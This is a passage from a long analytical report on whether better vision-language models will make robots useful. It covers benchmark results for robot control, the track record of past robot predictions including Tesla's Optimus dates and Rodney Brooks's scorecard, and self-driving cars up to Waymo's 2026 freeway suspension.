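Better pictures and measurements removed about 60% of the errors. The 22% of answers that were still wrong drew the wrong conclusion from good information. Choosing what to look at is a reasoning skill, so better models should improve at it without new hardware. Depth readings come from a sensor, which a robot can have whichever model it runs.

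Six of the seven models did worst at moving an object from one place to another. For all seven, more attempts failed before the model picked up the right object than at any later stage, and the most common early mistake was picking up the wrong one.

ROAM-Bench leaves out most of the physical difficulty, because the simulator does the grasping. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) requires more of the model. Models had to tell a simulated arm how many millimetres to move, how far to rotate its gripper and when to close it. Ordinary software then worked out the joint movements. The tasks included grasping a bottle, putting a cube in a bowl and passing an object between two arms. A scripted expert had already completed every test scene, so the robot was physically able to do all of them.

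The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, completed 54% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within three points of it. In a hand-labelled run, Qwen found the target object every time, but it understood the robot's position relative to the object in only 79% of attempts. When it made a visible error, it noticed 74% of the time but corrected it on the spot only 47% of the time.

As in ROAM-Bench, much depended on where the model looked. In the standard test, the model could move the camera and got one picture at a time. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues gave it five fixed views at once, Qwen's success rate fell from 57.5% to 27.9%, and its rate for putting a cube in a bowl fell from 85% to 5%. A robot whose cameras can't move to the right place will lose some of the benefit of a good model.

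No model completed a longer task, placing five objects in a basket, in 20 attempts each. The researchers see this as a failure to combine skills, but compounding errors could explain it. Qwen placed 61 of the 100 objects. If each placement had an independent 61% chance of success, Qwen would place all five in about 8% of attempts (0.61⁵) and would have about a 17% chance of never doing so in 20 attempts. A result of zero is therefore not very surprising, and it doesn't show a separate weakness at long tasks.

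VABench didn't include Astra or Opus 5.5, so the best current score is probably higher. Wang and colleagues describe Astra using two robot arms to fold a T-shirt into a square after its sides had been tucked in. Astra wrote code that picked out the shirt by its colour, then estimated that it was 363 millimetres long and 300 wide. To make the shirt 63 millimetres shorter, the arms had to fold up a strip of that depth at the bottom, moving the hem twice as far, about 125 millimetres. After the arms made the fold, Astra measured the shirt again to check the result.

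In this case, the robot's movement came almost directly from the model's geometry. But this is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate a point, and cloth tolerates small errors in position and force. The same calculation would be less useful for a wine glass, where the difficult part begins when the gripper touches the stem.

### Putting a better reasoner inside the controller

In ROAM-Bench and VABench, the model chooses what to do and separate software moves the robot. A VLA does both jobs in one model, which started as a VLM. To find out whether a better VLM makes a better VLA, researchers build VLAs from different VLMs, keep everything else the same and compare how well the VLAs control a robot.

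Yang and colleagues trained a small open vision-language model on millions of questions about planning, pointing and spatial relations. Its average score on 12 reasoning tests rose from 15.2 to 45.3. They then built vision-language-action models from the original and improved versions and tested them on three kinds of simulated robot.

| Starting VLM | WidowX arm | Google robot | Two-armed robot |
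|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Trained on general reasoning questions | 43.2% | 68.7% | 54.5% |
| Trained on questions about the robots' own scenes | 65.1% | 76.2% | 67.5% |

Tripling the model's reasoning score barely changed how well it controlled robots, but training it on questions about what the robots would see helped a lot. The subject of the questions hardly mattered, since spatial questions alone, pointing questions alone, and a mix of general and planning questions each brought the WidowX arm's score to between 60% and 63%. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from getting the model used to what the robots see.

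Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, compared nine open vision-language models (VLMs). They gave each the same small add-on for producing movements, which added less than 1% more parameters, and trained them on the same robot data. In a simulator called Calvin, VLMs that scored higher on general question-answering tests also controlled the robot better. In two other simulators, SimplerEnv and LIBERO, test scores had no clear relationship with robot control. The smallest VLM, KosMos-2, came last in Calvin and first in SimplerEnv.

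The researchers also gave some of the VLMs extra training in robot-related skills such as pointing and judging distances. These VLMs improved at the skills for which the researchers report scores, but in Calvin none of them controlled the robot better than before, and most did slightly worse.

The vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns a picture into numbers the rest of the model can use, mattered most. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept one model's vision encoder fixed during robot training, its success rate in SimplerEnv fell from 55% to 13%. Keeping its word representations fixed lowered the rate by only three points. They suggest that a VLM learns to extract the visual information it needs to answer questions, which isn't enough for precise movement. Rough positions are enough to tell that a mug is behind a kettle, but putting a gripper on the mug's handle requires much finer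 detail.

Yuan and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained a VLM with 8 billion parameters to plan, point and spot mistakes, then compared VLAs built from it and from the original on LIBERO. After 10,000 steps of robot training, the VLA built from the improved VLM scored 92% and the other scored 82%. After 80,000 steps, the scores were 97% and 96%. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports larger gains, of 7.6 to 21.4 points, from changing only the VLM's parameters, with identical later training. But even that improved VLA completed only 7.6% of the tasks in RoboDojo, the simulated test on which the leading model averaged 36%.

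Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how much the model learns during robot training. Long training that changes the whole model can teach it to see properly, whichever VLM the developers started with. The choice of VLM matters much more when the training is short or leaves the vision encoder unchanged. This would explain why the lead on LIBERO shrank from ten points to one.

An experiment in *VLM4VLA* supports this explanation. The researchers first trained a VLM, including its vision encoder, to predict movements from pictures of real robots. This raised the success rate from 27.6% to 45.7% when they kept the vision encoder fixed during later robot training, but only from 56.3% to 59.4% when they let the encoder keep learning.

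The robot's viewpoint can't be the whole explanation, because some of the extra questions in *VLM4VLA* used pictures from the same simulator as the final test and still didn't help. Yang and colleagues say their last stage trained the part of the VLA that produces movements, so their robots may have depended more on the visual abilities the VLM already had.

The tests also make it hard to tell how much a better VLM helps. Each SimplerEnv score in *VLM4VLA* comes from 96 attempts, and KosMos-2 succeeded in only two more than the runner-up. On LIBERO, scores of 96% and 97% leave little room for a better VLM to improve the result. Yuan and colleagues also tried a harder version that changes things like the camera position, lighting and layout. Their VLA fell from 97.3% to 76.0%, and a rival fell from 97.1% to 69.6%. The two VLAs differ in more than their VLMs, so better reasoning may not explain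 the smaller drop, but the easier version clearly missed a difference between them.

A VLA can also do well on a familiar task without much reasoning. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) proposes comparing the VLA with a program that has no training of its own. The program finds the recorded moments most similar to the current scene and reuses the movements that followed them. If it scores nearly as well as the VLA, the VLA's score can't show whether reasoning helped.

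Chen and Manchester (2026), in *Position*, argue that success rates can't show whether a VLA reasons about physics, since it may be matching the instruction to a familiar object or scene. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) separates understanding from movement by keeping the movement the same and changing what the robot has to understand. If a robot can pick up a block when someone names its colour, but picks the wrong one when it has to work out which block the instruction means, poor grasping doesn't explain the error.

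For a forecast, the most useful effect of a better VLM may be reducing the data a robot needs. Yuan and colleagues tested their VLM on seven simulated tasks without giving it any recordings from that simulator. The VLM chose the points to touch, and simple software made the movements. It succeeded 65% of the time on average, compared with 73% for π0.5 after training on 400 demonstrations of each task. Coming this close with 2,800 fewer demonstrations is a substantial reduction in data and good evidence for the optimistic view.

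### Which failures better reasoning would remove

For a robot clearing a table, the main kinds of failure look like this:

| Failure | Example | Would better reasoning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Taking a plate from someone who is still eating | Mostly |
| Wrong order | Pulling out the bottom plate of a stack | Mostly |
| Unnoticed error | Carrying on after a fork has fallen on the floor | Mostly, if a camera can see it |
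| Misjudged position | Closing the gripper beside a mug's handle | Partly |
| Slip | Losing hold of a greasy plate | Rarely |
| Wrong force | Squeezing a wine glass until it cracks | Rarely |
| Worn or weak parts | A joint that no longer moves accurately | No |

Yuan and colleagues also tried their model on real robots, with six attempts at each task and no practice. It picked up tools by the correct part in all six attempts, while the two older models they tested each did so in two. It separated a stack of cups one at a time in four attempts, and neither older model succeeded at this. These tasks depend on choosing the right place or order. The model succeeded only once at opening a cabinet door, where the gripper has to follow a curve without losing the handle. Six attempts are too few for exact rates, but the pattern fits the table.

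The same model detected some of its mistakes. While making milk tea, the robot failed to press the switch on the tea dispenser, identified the failure from the camera images and succeeded on the second attempt. In another test, a person kept moving the plate where the robot was supposed to put a corn cob, and the robot found the plate again each time. Recovering from mistakes may not always require a more capable general model. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a small add-on that predicts failure from a trained VLA's internal signals and then starts a recovery movement, without retraining the VLA.

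A better model will judge positions more accurately, but depth readings and training on images from the robot's own cameras can also help, and companies can already use both.

Yuan and colleagues did not rely on reasoning for tasks that depend on force. When they had a robot wipe a vase and plug in a charger, their model guided the robot only until it made contact. Another model, which receives force readings, then took over. This is consistent with Brooks's argument about touch, but it also suggests that a force sensor and a model trained to use it could be enough for some of these tasks.

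Suppose a robot chooses the right action 70% of the time and carries out 80% of those choices successfully. It then succeeds 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). Perfect reasoning would raise that to 80%, but the remaining failures would all be failures of control, which smarter models could not prevent.

Better reasoning can still help the robot recover from failures it can undo. In VABench, Qwen detected 74% of errors. If the robot detects its failed movements at that rate and gets one independent second try, its success rate rises from 80% to about 92%. If it detects every failure, the rate rises to 96%.

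None of these studies counts failures by cause on robots doing paid work, so the real values of q and c are unknown, and they probably vary a lot between jobs. A robot that folds towels all day has few decisions to make, so most of its failures should come from control, and a smarter model would add little. A household robot has to decide what is rubbish, what is fragile and what belongs in which cupboard, so better models should bring noticeable benefits sooner. This happened with π0.7's air fryer, where spoken coaching improved the result without any new movement data. But the robot's success with wet, heavy and breakable things still depends on its grip.

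## How predictions about robots have turned out

Brooks's warning about thinking "this time is different" is persuasive only if past forecasts of when robots would arrive were usually too early. Optimists reply that general models have changed robotics so much that old mistakes are a poor guide to the next five years. Many past predictions were badly wrong, but the famous failures come from a handful of people. The forecaster with the best-known record mostly made predictions that delays could not prove wrong.

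### From Herbert Simon to Optimus

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He also predicted, in a passage usually left out when he is quoted, that people would keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Machines could not do all human work by 1985, but Simon was right about where people would be hardest to replace. People who hold the middle view make much the same point today when they expect robots to be useful in warehouses before homes.

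In "Rise of the Robots", a Scientific American article of December 1999, Moravec expected a new generation of robots each decade, with minds comparable to a lizard's by 2010, a mouse's by 2020, a monkey's by 2030 and a person's by 2040. He based this schedule on computing power, estimating from the work done by the retina that a human-level robot would need about 100 trillion instructions per second. Chips made for robots already exceed 100 trillion operations per second, ahead of his schedule, although these operations are simpler than the instructions he had in mind. Robots themselves have fallen behind the schedule. Taking out the rubbish, one of the chores he expected by 2010, still had "significant limits in the laboratory" when Epoch AI graded it in February 2026.

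Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more careful. His article "A Robot in Every Home", in Scientific American's January 2007 issue, compared robotics to the personal computer business of the 1970s and imagined robots becoming part of daily life, but he didn't say when. The article did mention that South Korea's communications ministry hoped to have a robot in every Korean home by 2013, which didn't happen.

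Elon Musk has given far more dates than any of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk claims Tesla will debut a humanoid robot next year* (2021) covered the announcement of Tesla's robot, now called Optimus. Electrek (2022) reported the first production date, and Fortune (2024) reported the first dates for factory work and deliveries outside Tesla. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) lists what Musk promised for 2025. The two latest dates come from eWeek's *Elon Musk* (2026) and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

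| Who and when | Prediction | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a person can do | 1985 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots for "vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage" | 2010 | Wrong, though small robot vacuums were common |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots that learn on the job, with mouse-like minds | 2020 | Late; learning worked mostly in laboratories |
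| Gates, 2007 | Robots "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives" | None | Impossible to score |
| Musk, August 2021 | A prototype of Optimus | 2022 | Right |
| Musk, April 2022 | "A shot at being in production for version 1" | 2023 | About three years late |
| Musk, April 2024 | Optimus working in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | Deliveries outside Tesla | End of 2025 | Missed |
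| Musk, July 2024 | "High production" for other companies, "hopefully" | 2026 | Missed, barring a surprise this month |
| Musk, January 2025 | "Roughly 10,000 Optimus robots" built, several thousand of them useful | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, January 2026 | Sales to the public | End of 2027 | Open |
| Musk, December 2026 | "A very useful robot", made at scale | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Open |

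### How Tesla's dates moved

Tesla has kept two of its dates for Optimus, but neither required the robot to do any useful work. It showed a walking prototype in September 2022, and by October 2026 it had started early production, meeting a January plan to do so before the end of the year. Tesla has missed every date so far by which Optimus was supposed to be useful.

Outsiders often had trouble telling how far along Tesla's Optimus robot was. Fortune recounts that in early 2024, Musk posted a video of Optimus folding laundry, and viewers noticed a person almost out of the frame controlling it. That June, Tesla claimed that two of the robots were doing factory tasks on their own. In January 2026, Musk said that Optimus had done "some basic tasks" but was not in use "in a material way". Electrek takes this to mean that no robots were doing useful work, which goes slightly further than what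 Musk said, though even his description falls far short of several thousand useful robots.

In April 2024, Optimus was supposed to reach someone outside Tesla in about 20 months. By January 2026, 21 months later, the expected wait had grown to 23 months because the target date had moved back about two years.

The expected date has held fairly steady since January. Musk said in April that Optimus should be useful outside Tesla "sometime next year", according to TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026), and in October he narrowed this to around the end of 2027, about 13 months from now. Over the whole period, the date slipped 24 months in 32, or three months for every four that passed. Outside deliveries would begin in spring 2031 if the date kept slipping at that average rate, or in about a year if it holds as it has since January. One product's history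 is too little evidence to choose between these projections.

Tesla's reasons for delay have also changed. In April 2025, Musk attributed delays to export controls on the rare-earth materials in the robot's motors (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, he wrote that early production would be "agonizingly slow" because almost every part was new (Fortune, 2026). When the unveiling of the third version slipped from early to mid-2026, Tesla said this was because competitors study its videos frame by frame (Electrek).

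By October, Musk was talking about problems with the robot itself. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the AI, the hands and the durability all still needed work. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and Musk wanted to make sure a robot wouldn't wear out after a month. Tesla also lacks a fleet of robots to collect training data, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Brooks and Goldberg describe much the same obstacles, which money alone won't remove quickly.

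The October plan for Optimus was to start with companies that have dangerous or repetitive industrial work. In December, however, Musk said the robot could reach homes in roughly a year, at about the same time as the first industrial customers would get it. Outsiders can't yet check either claim against production figures. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, that Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest one to arrive will limit how many robots Tesla can build.

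### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, so that people could hold him to them. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He labelled events "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. Some events have both of the first two labels, which gives a range of years.

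His main predictions about robots concern physical abilities that most people take for granted:

| What the robot can do | Prediction in 2018 | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Open |
| Get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026; expensive product, 2030; affordable product, 2035 | No demonstration, according to Brooks |
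| Help elderly people physically with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks called it right |
| Carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025; in use no earlier than 2028 | Brooks called both right |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported that over eight years suction grippers had become much better at picking things out of jumbled piles, while hands with jointed fingers had improved very slowly. Some wheeled robots, such as Amazon's Astro, found their way around houses well but couldn't manage a single step. He wrote that a child of three or four could walk through a cluttered house without damaging it, and that a nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the packages were light.

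In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026), Brooks declared his predictions about elder care and deliveries right, 18 months before the ten years were up. He argued that eight years had passed without visible progress. He knew of no demonstration of even one elder care task that worked "again and again". He recalled a 2019 film in which a humanoid climbed out of a van and carried a package up three steps, and he thought robots were not much closer to doing even that in real deliveries. The robots that deliver meals in some cities need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out and one to help remotely.

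These early judgments are probably correct. A company that can't reliably demonstrate a robot helping someone out of bed in mid-2026 is unlikely to have one helping with several such tasks by the end of 2027. But Brooks is judging his own predictions, and he would have lost nothing by waiting until January 2028.

His comments on home robots are more puzzling. He says the predictions for 2030 and 2035 are "in real danger" because nobody has shown such a robot in a laboratory. By his own rules, a lack of progress makes "no earlier than 2030" safer. He seems to treat 2030 as the year he hoped the robot would arrive. He does something similar when he says his predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic". The dates held up as limits on how soon things could happen, but they were poor estimates of when they would.

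### Why "no earlier than" is hard to get wrong

Under the scoring rule in Brooks's first scorecard, a prediction of "no earlier than 2019" is right if the event had not happened by the end of 2018, whether it then happens in 2019, in 2090 or never. Such a prediction can be wrong only if the event happens early, so it becomes more likely to be right with each year that passes without the event.

One of Brooks's space predictions shows how his labels differ. He predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week no earlier than 2022, but by 2026. Both companies that offer these flights have paused them, so he was right about the first date and wrong about the second.

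He has also been right with some predictions that gave a range of dates, which a delay could have proved wrong. For example, he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027, and language models took that role in 2023. He admits that he was lucky with the date and hadn't known what the next big thing would be.

His "no earlier than" predictions were meaningful too, because in 2018 many people thought he was far too pessimistic, and companies were promising some of these things much sooner. He turned out to be right, but that doesn't show how much longer these things will take.

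Stating forecasts as probabilities would fix this. A common way to score them is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. If they believe the chance is q but report p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

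Suppose Maria and Tom, the engineers who disagreed about greasy pans, had each considered Brooks's elder-care robot in January 2018. Both thought it very unlikely before 2028, so both could have written "no earlier than 2028", but only Maria expected it fairly soon after that. Each score below is an average over their three probabilities.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2037 | Score if it arrives in 2035 | Score if it arrives in 2045 |
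|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 5% | 50% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Tom | 1% | 5% | 15% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| "No earlier than 2028" | – | – | – | Right | Right |

If Maria and Tom state their forecasts as probabilities, Maria scores better if the robot arrives in 2035, and Tom scores much better if it arrives in 2045. Brooks's label would give them the same score in either case. A care home deciding whether to train more staff would need to know which of them to believe.

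Scoring would also be a fairer way to judge Musk's predictions. In 2022, he said Tesla had "a shot" at production the next year, "hopefully". If he meant 30%, the penalty for the miss would be only 0.09. In January 2025, he said he was "confident" that several thousand robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. If that meant 90%, the penalty would be 0.81. The second forecast was much worse, but a list of missed dates would count both simply as misses.

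A vaguely worded prediction is as hard to prove wrong as one that gives only an earliest or latest date. In January 2016, the robotics journalist Eugene Demaitre predicted that robots would enter households that year, but that "not all will make it over the threshold". That December, he reviewed this and four other predictions in *How Well Did Our 2016 Robots and Markets Predictions Do?* (Demaitre, 2016), and admitted that one of them, about industrial automation raising productivity, had been "pretty safe".

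Brooks's newest prediction about humanoids has a similar weakness. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but adds that it may improve a lot. By 2036, a robot might fold laundry and load dishwashers all day, yet be hopeless at lighting a match. Brooks could reasonably call that pathetic even if the robot's owner had good reason to think it a very good robot. A more precise prediction would name ten household tasks and the speed and success rate a robot must reach on each.

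Human help also makes it harder to judge whether a prediction has come true. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have happened but depend on people behind the scenes, as he says driverless taxis do. The category is reasonable, since most people wouldn't call a household robot a robot housekeeper if a teleoperator handled every difficult movement. But he added it only in 2025, seven years after making the predictions, and he decides what belongs in it. Anyone could have decided if the original wording had included a maximum intervention rate.

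Press coverage tends to leave out these distinctions. Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, gives the elder-care prediction as an example of how Brooks's record has held up. He reports that no such robot was in sight in January 2026, but doesn't mention that the prediction would still have been correct if one had been only two years away.

### Predictions that were too cautious

Sceptics have also been wrong, sometimes within a year. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoids would fall because companies were struggling to find products that customers wanted. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* notes that one company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion of this at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier.

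The forecasters still think they may have been right about the products. They had assumed investors would wait for evidence of useful work, but investors were paying for the chance that general AI models would make humanoids useful later. That is a good reason not to count funding as evidence of practical impact. But funding still matters to when robots become useful, because it pays for the training data and factories they need.

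Running robots have improved much faster than many people expected. In April 2025, the fastest humanoid in a Beijing half marathon took about two hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a humanoid built by the phone maker Honor finished in about 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human world record. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest people over five kilometres by about 2028. Honor's robot beat the human record about two years before that date, though over a half marathon.

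Running doesn't involve handling anything, and the organisers can choose the course, so this result is better evidence for the middle view than for a robot housekeeper by 2030. Holson's Robot Olympics are closer to housework, and the robots did better than he had expected there too. Jie Tan of Google DeepMind has also had to shorten his forecast.

Brooks has also been surprised by how fast hardware can progress. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, so the total grew about 38% a year. He had made no specific prediction about these launches, but he says he didn't foresee so many and calls the growth rate very high for any complex technology.

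Even at that pace, robot adoption would fall far short of the boldest current forecasts. Brooks mentions the head of a humanoid robot company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Even if all of the roughly 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 had gone to American households, the number of homes with one would have to quadruple every year until the end of 2030 to reach that total. At Falcon 9's growth rate, it would take about 18 years.

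### Which predictions people remember

A list of famous failures is a biased sample. Suppose half of 100 dated predictions about robots come true. If writers keep quoting 20 of the failures and only three of the successes, 87% of the predictions their readers see will be wrong. Writers quote successes less often because they sound obvious afterwards. For example, Tesla kept its promise of a prototype in 2022, so few people now quote it.

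Repetition also makes the record look worse, because eight of the twelve predictions in the table are Musk's and all eight concern one robot. When Tesla fell behind on the hands and the AI, it missed several dates at once, so these predictions are not independent tests of how well people forecast robots. They are good evidence about Musk's dates but much weaker evidence about Levine's.

Cautious statements from the robotics industry get less attention than bold ones. Brooks recounts that in December 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted several heads of humanoid companies who were trying to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave, compared humanoids to the Newton, a hand-held computer that Apple launched too early. Two months later, Physical Intelligence described Weave's robots folding customers' clothes in a laundromat. If humanoids disappoint, people will probably quote the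 executive who promised them in 13 million homes rather than Dogrusoz.

Almost everyone in this debate also has a financial interest in it. Predicting an early date can help Tesla or Physical Intelligence attract investors and staff. Brooks co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, so he benefits if customers doubt that walking robots are coming soon. These interests are a reason to trust forecasts with detailed resolution criteria more than forecasts that only sound confident, though they don't make anyone's arguments wrong.

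Despite these problems, the missed forecasts show a pattern. Robots have often demonstrated new abilities by the predicted date, and some feats came early, but useful work done day after day without much help has repeatedly taken longer than predicted. Levine's estimate for 2030 is for this kind of sustained work, since it requires a robot that can run a household for six months or more. Past errors are therefore a reason to add several years to his date, but not to assume that his robots will stop improving.

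## Self-driving cars as a test of robotics forecasting

Self-driving cars are the one kind of robot whose forecasts people can follow from a failed demonstration to a paid service. In March 2004, DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a 142-mile desert course. No vehicle finished, and the best travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Volkswagen from Stanford University won in just under seven hours.

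The desert had no traffic lights or pedestrians, and the organisers gave each team its route as a list of coordinates. Self-driving cars took much longer to handle ordinary streets. Google hired leading engineers from the races and started its own project in 2009. In October 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. The project became the company Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. The first public service therefore came 15 years after the desert race and five years after the convincing ride in Austin.

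### What companies promised

Most of the famous promises date from the years around that ride in Austin, when the remaining work looked small.

| Who and when | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015 | His 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | Late 2019 | About a year late, and then only in suburbs of Phoenix |
| Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed; Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
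| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities, through its company Cruise | 2019 | Three years late; General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars | 2022 | Missed; the whole fleet was about 4,000 cars in 2026 |
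| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |

Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late.

Consultants made bolder forecasts than the carmakers. In April 2017, the Boston Consulting Group expected shared self-driving electric cars to cover about a quarter of all miles driven in the United States by 2030, according to METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S* (2017). Automotive Fleet reported that the think tank RethinkX expected self-driving cars to cover 95%. RethinkX also expected the number of passenger vehicles on American roads to fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, according to Electric Cars Report (2017). Waymo's share of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year is still below 0.01%.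 Even if driverless cars cover ten times that share in 2030, both mileage forecasts will have been at least 250 times too high.

By September 2023, forecasters had become more pessimistic. S&P Global Mobility expected no widespread use of self-driving technology for a decade. That forecast still looks right for driving as a whole, but it would have been a poor guide for a San Francisco taxi company.

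The optimists of 2016 correctly predicted that driverless taxis would work in big cities, but they were wrong about the date and often about which company would succeed. Ford and General Motors gave up on driverless taxis before the technology made money, so their promises failed for a reason that no estimate of technical progress would have predicted. Similarly, a forecast that "robots will fold laundry by 2030" could come true even if every company now promising it goes out of business.

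### The position at the end of 2026

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the previous year's total, and by February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities with service at the end of October. In February, Waymo talked of adding more than 20 cities during the year, including London and Tokyo, and it has added perhaps half that many. This is still faster than Brooks expected in January, when he thought Waymo had a good shot at reaching ten.

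Most of those cities have few cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

Waymo's business isn't clearly profitable either. Its parent, Alphabet, doesn't publish separate results for it. The division that contains Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. Some of that loss comes from spending on expansion, but having paying customers doesn't yet prove that a robot covers its costs.

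The safety record on ordinary streets is good. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving on the same kinds of road, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. California's regulator counts any contact as a collision, however minor. By that measure, Waymo had 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters that *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) covers.

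Brooks ranks Amazon's Zoox a distant second. Its cars have no steering wheel, and at the start of the year the company was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied.

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each front passenger seat. Musk said there would be 500 cars in Austin by the end of that year, then cut the target to roughly 60. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment.

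Tesla then made more progress within a year than Brooks had predicted. Its Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). On 2 November, Tesla opened its service in Fort Worth, its seventh city with no employee in the car, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026). The Cybercab is carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December.

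Tesla's robotaxi service remains much smaller than Waymo's. It reached one million miles without a monitor in about early September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, while Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone that quarter. In December, Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that these may include miles with a monitor on board.

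### Off the freeways, twice

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed how its cars responded to closures and kept operating. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator.

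Waymo stopped all freeway rides that week and recalled about 4,000 cars to fix their software. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as the fleet's sixth recall. At the same time, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston amid flooding (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*).

Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July, starting in Phoenix, but the problem recurred. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing an "imminent hazard" (quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) attributes the order to repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering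 them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

These mistakes were very rare. Waymo drove about 28 million miles in California in the second quarter, so seven incidents works out to one every four million miles, or about 300 years of driving at 13,000 miles a year. The rate per freeway mile must be much higher.

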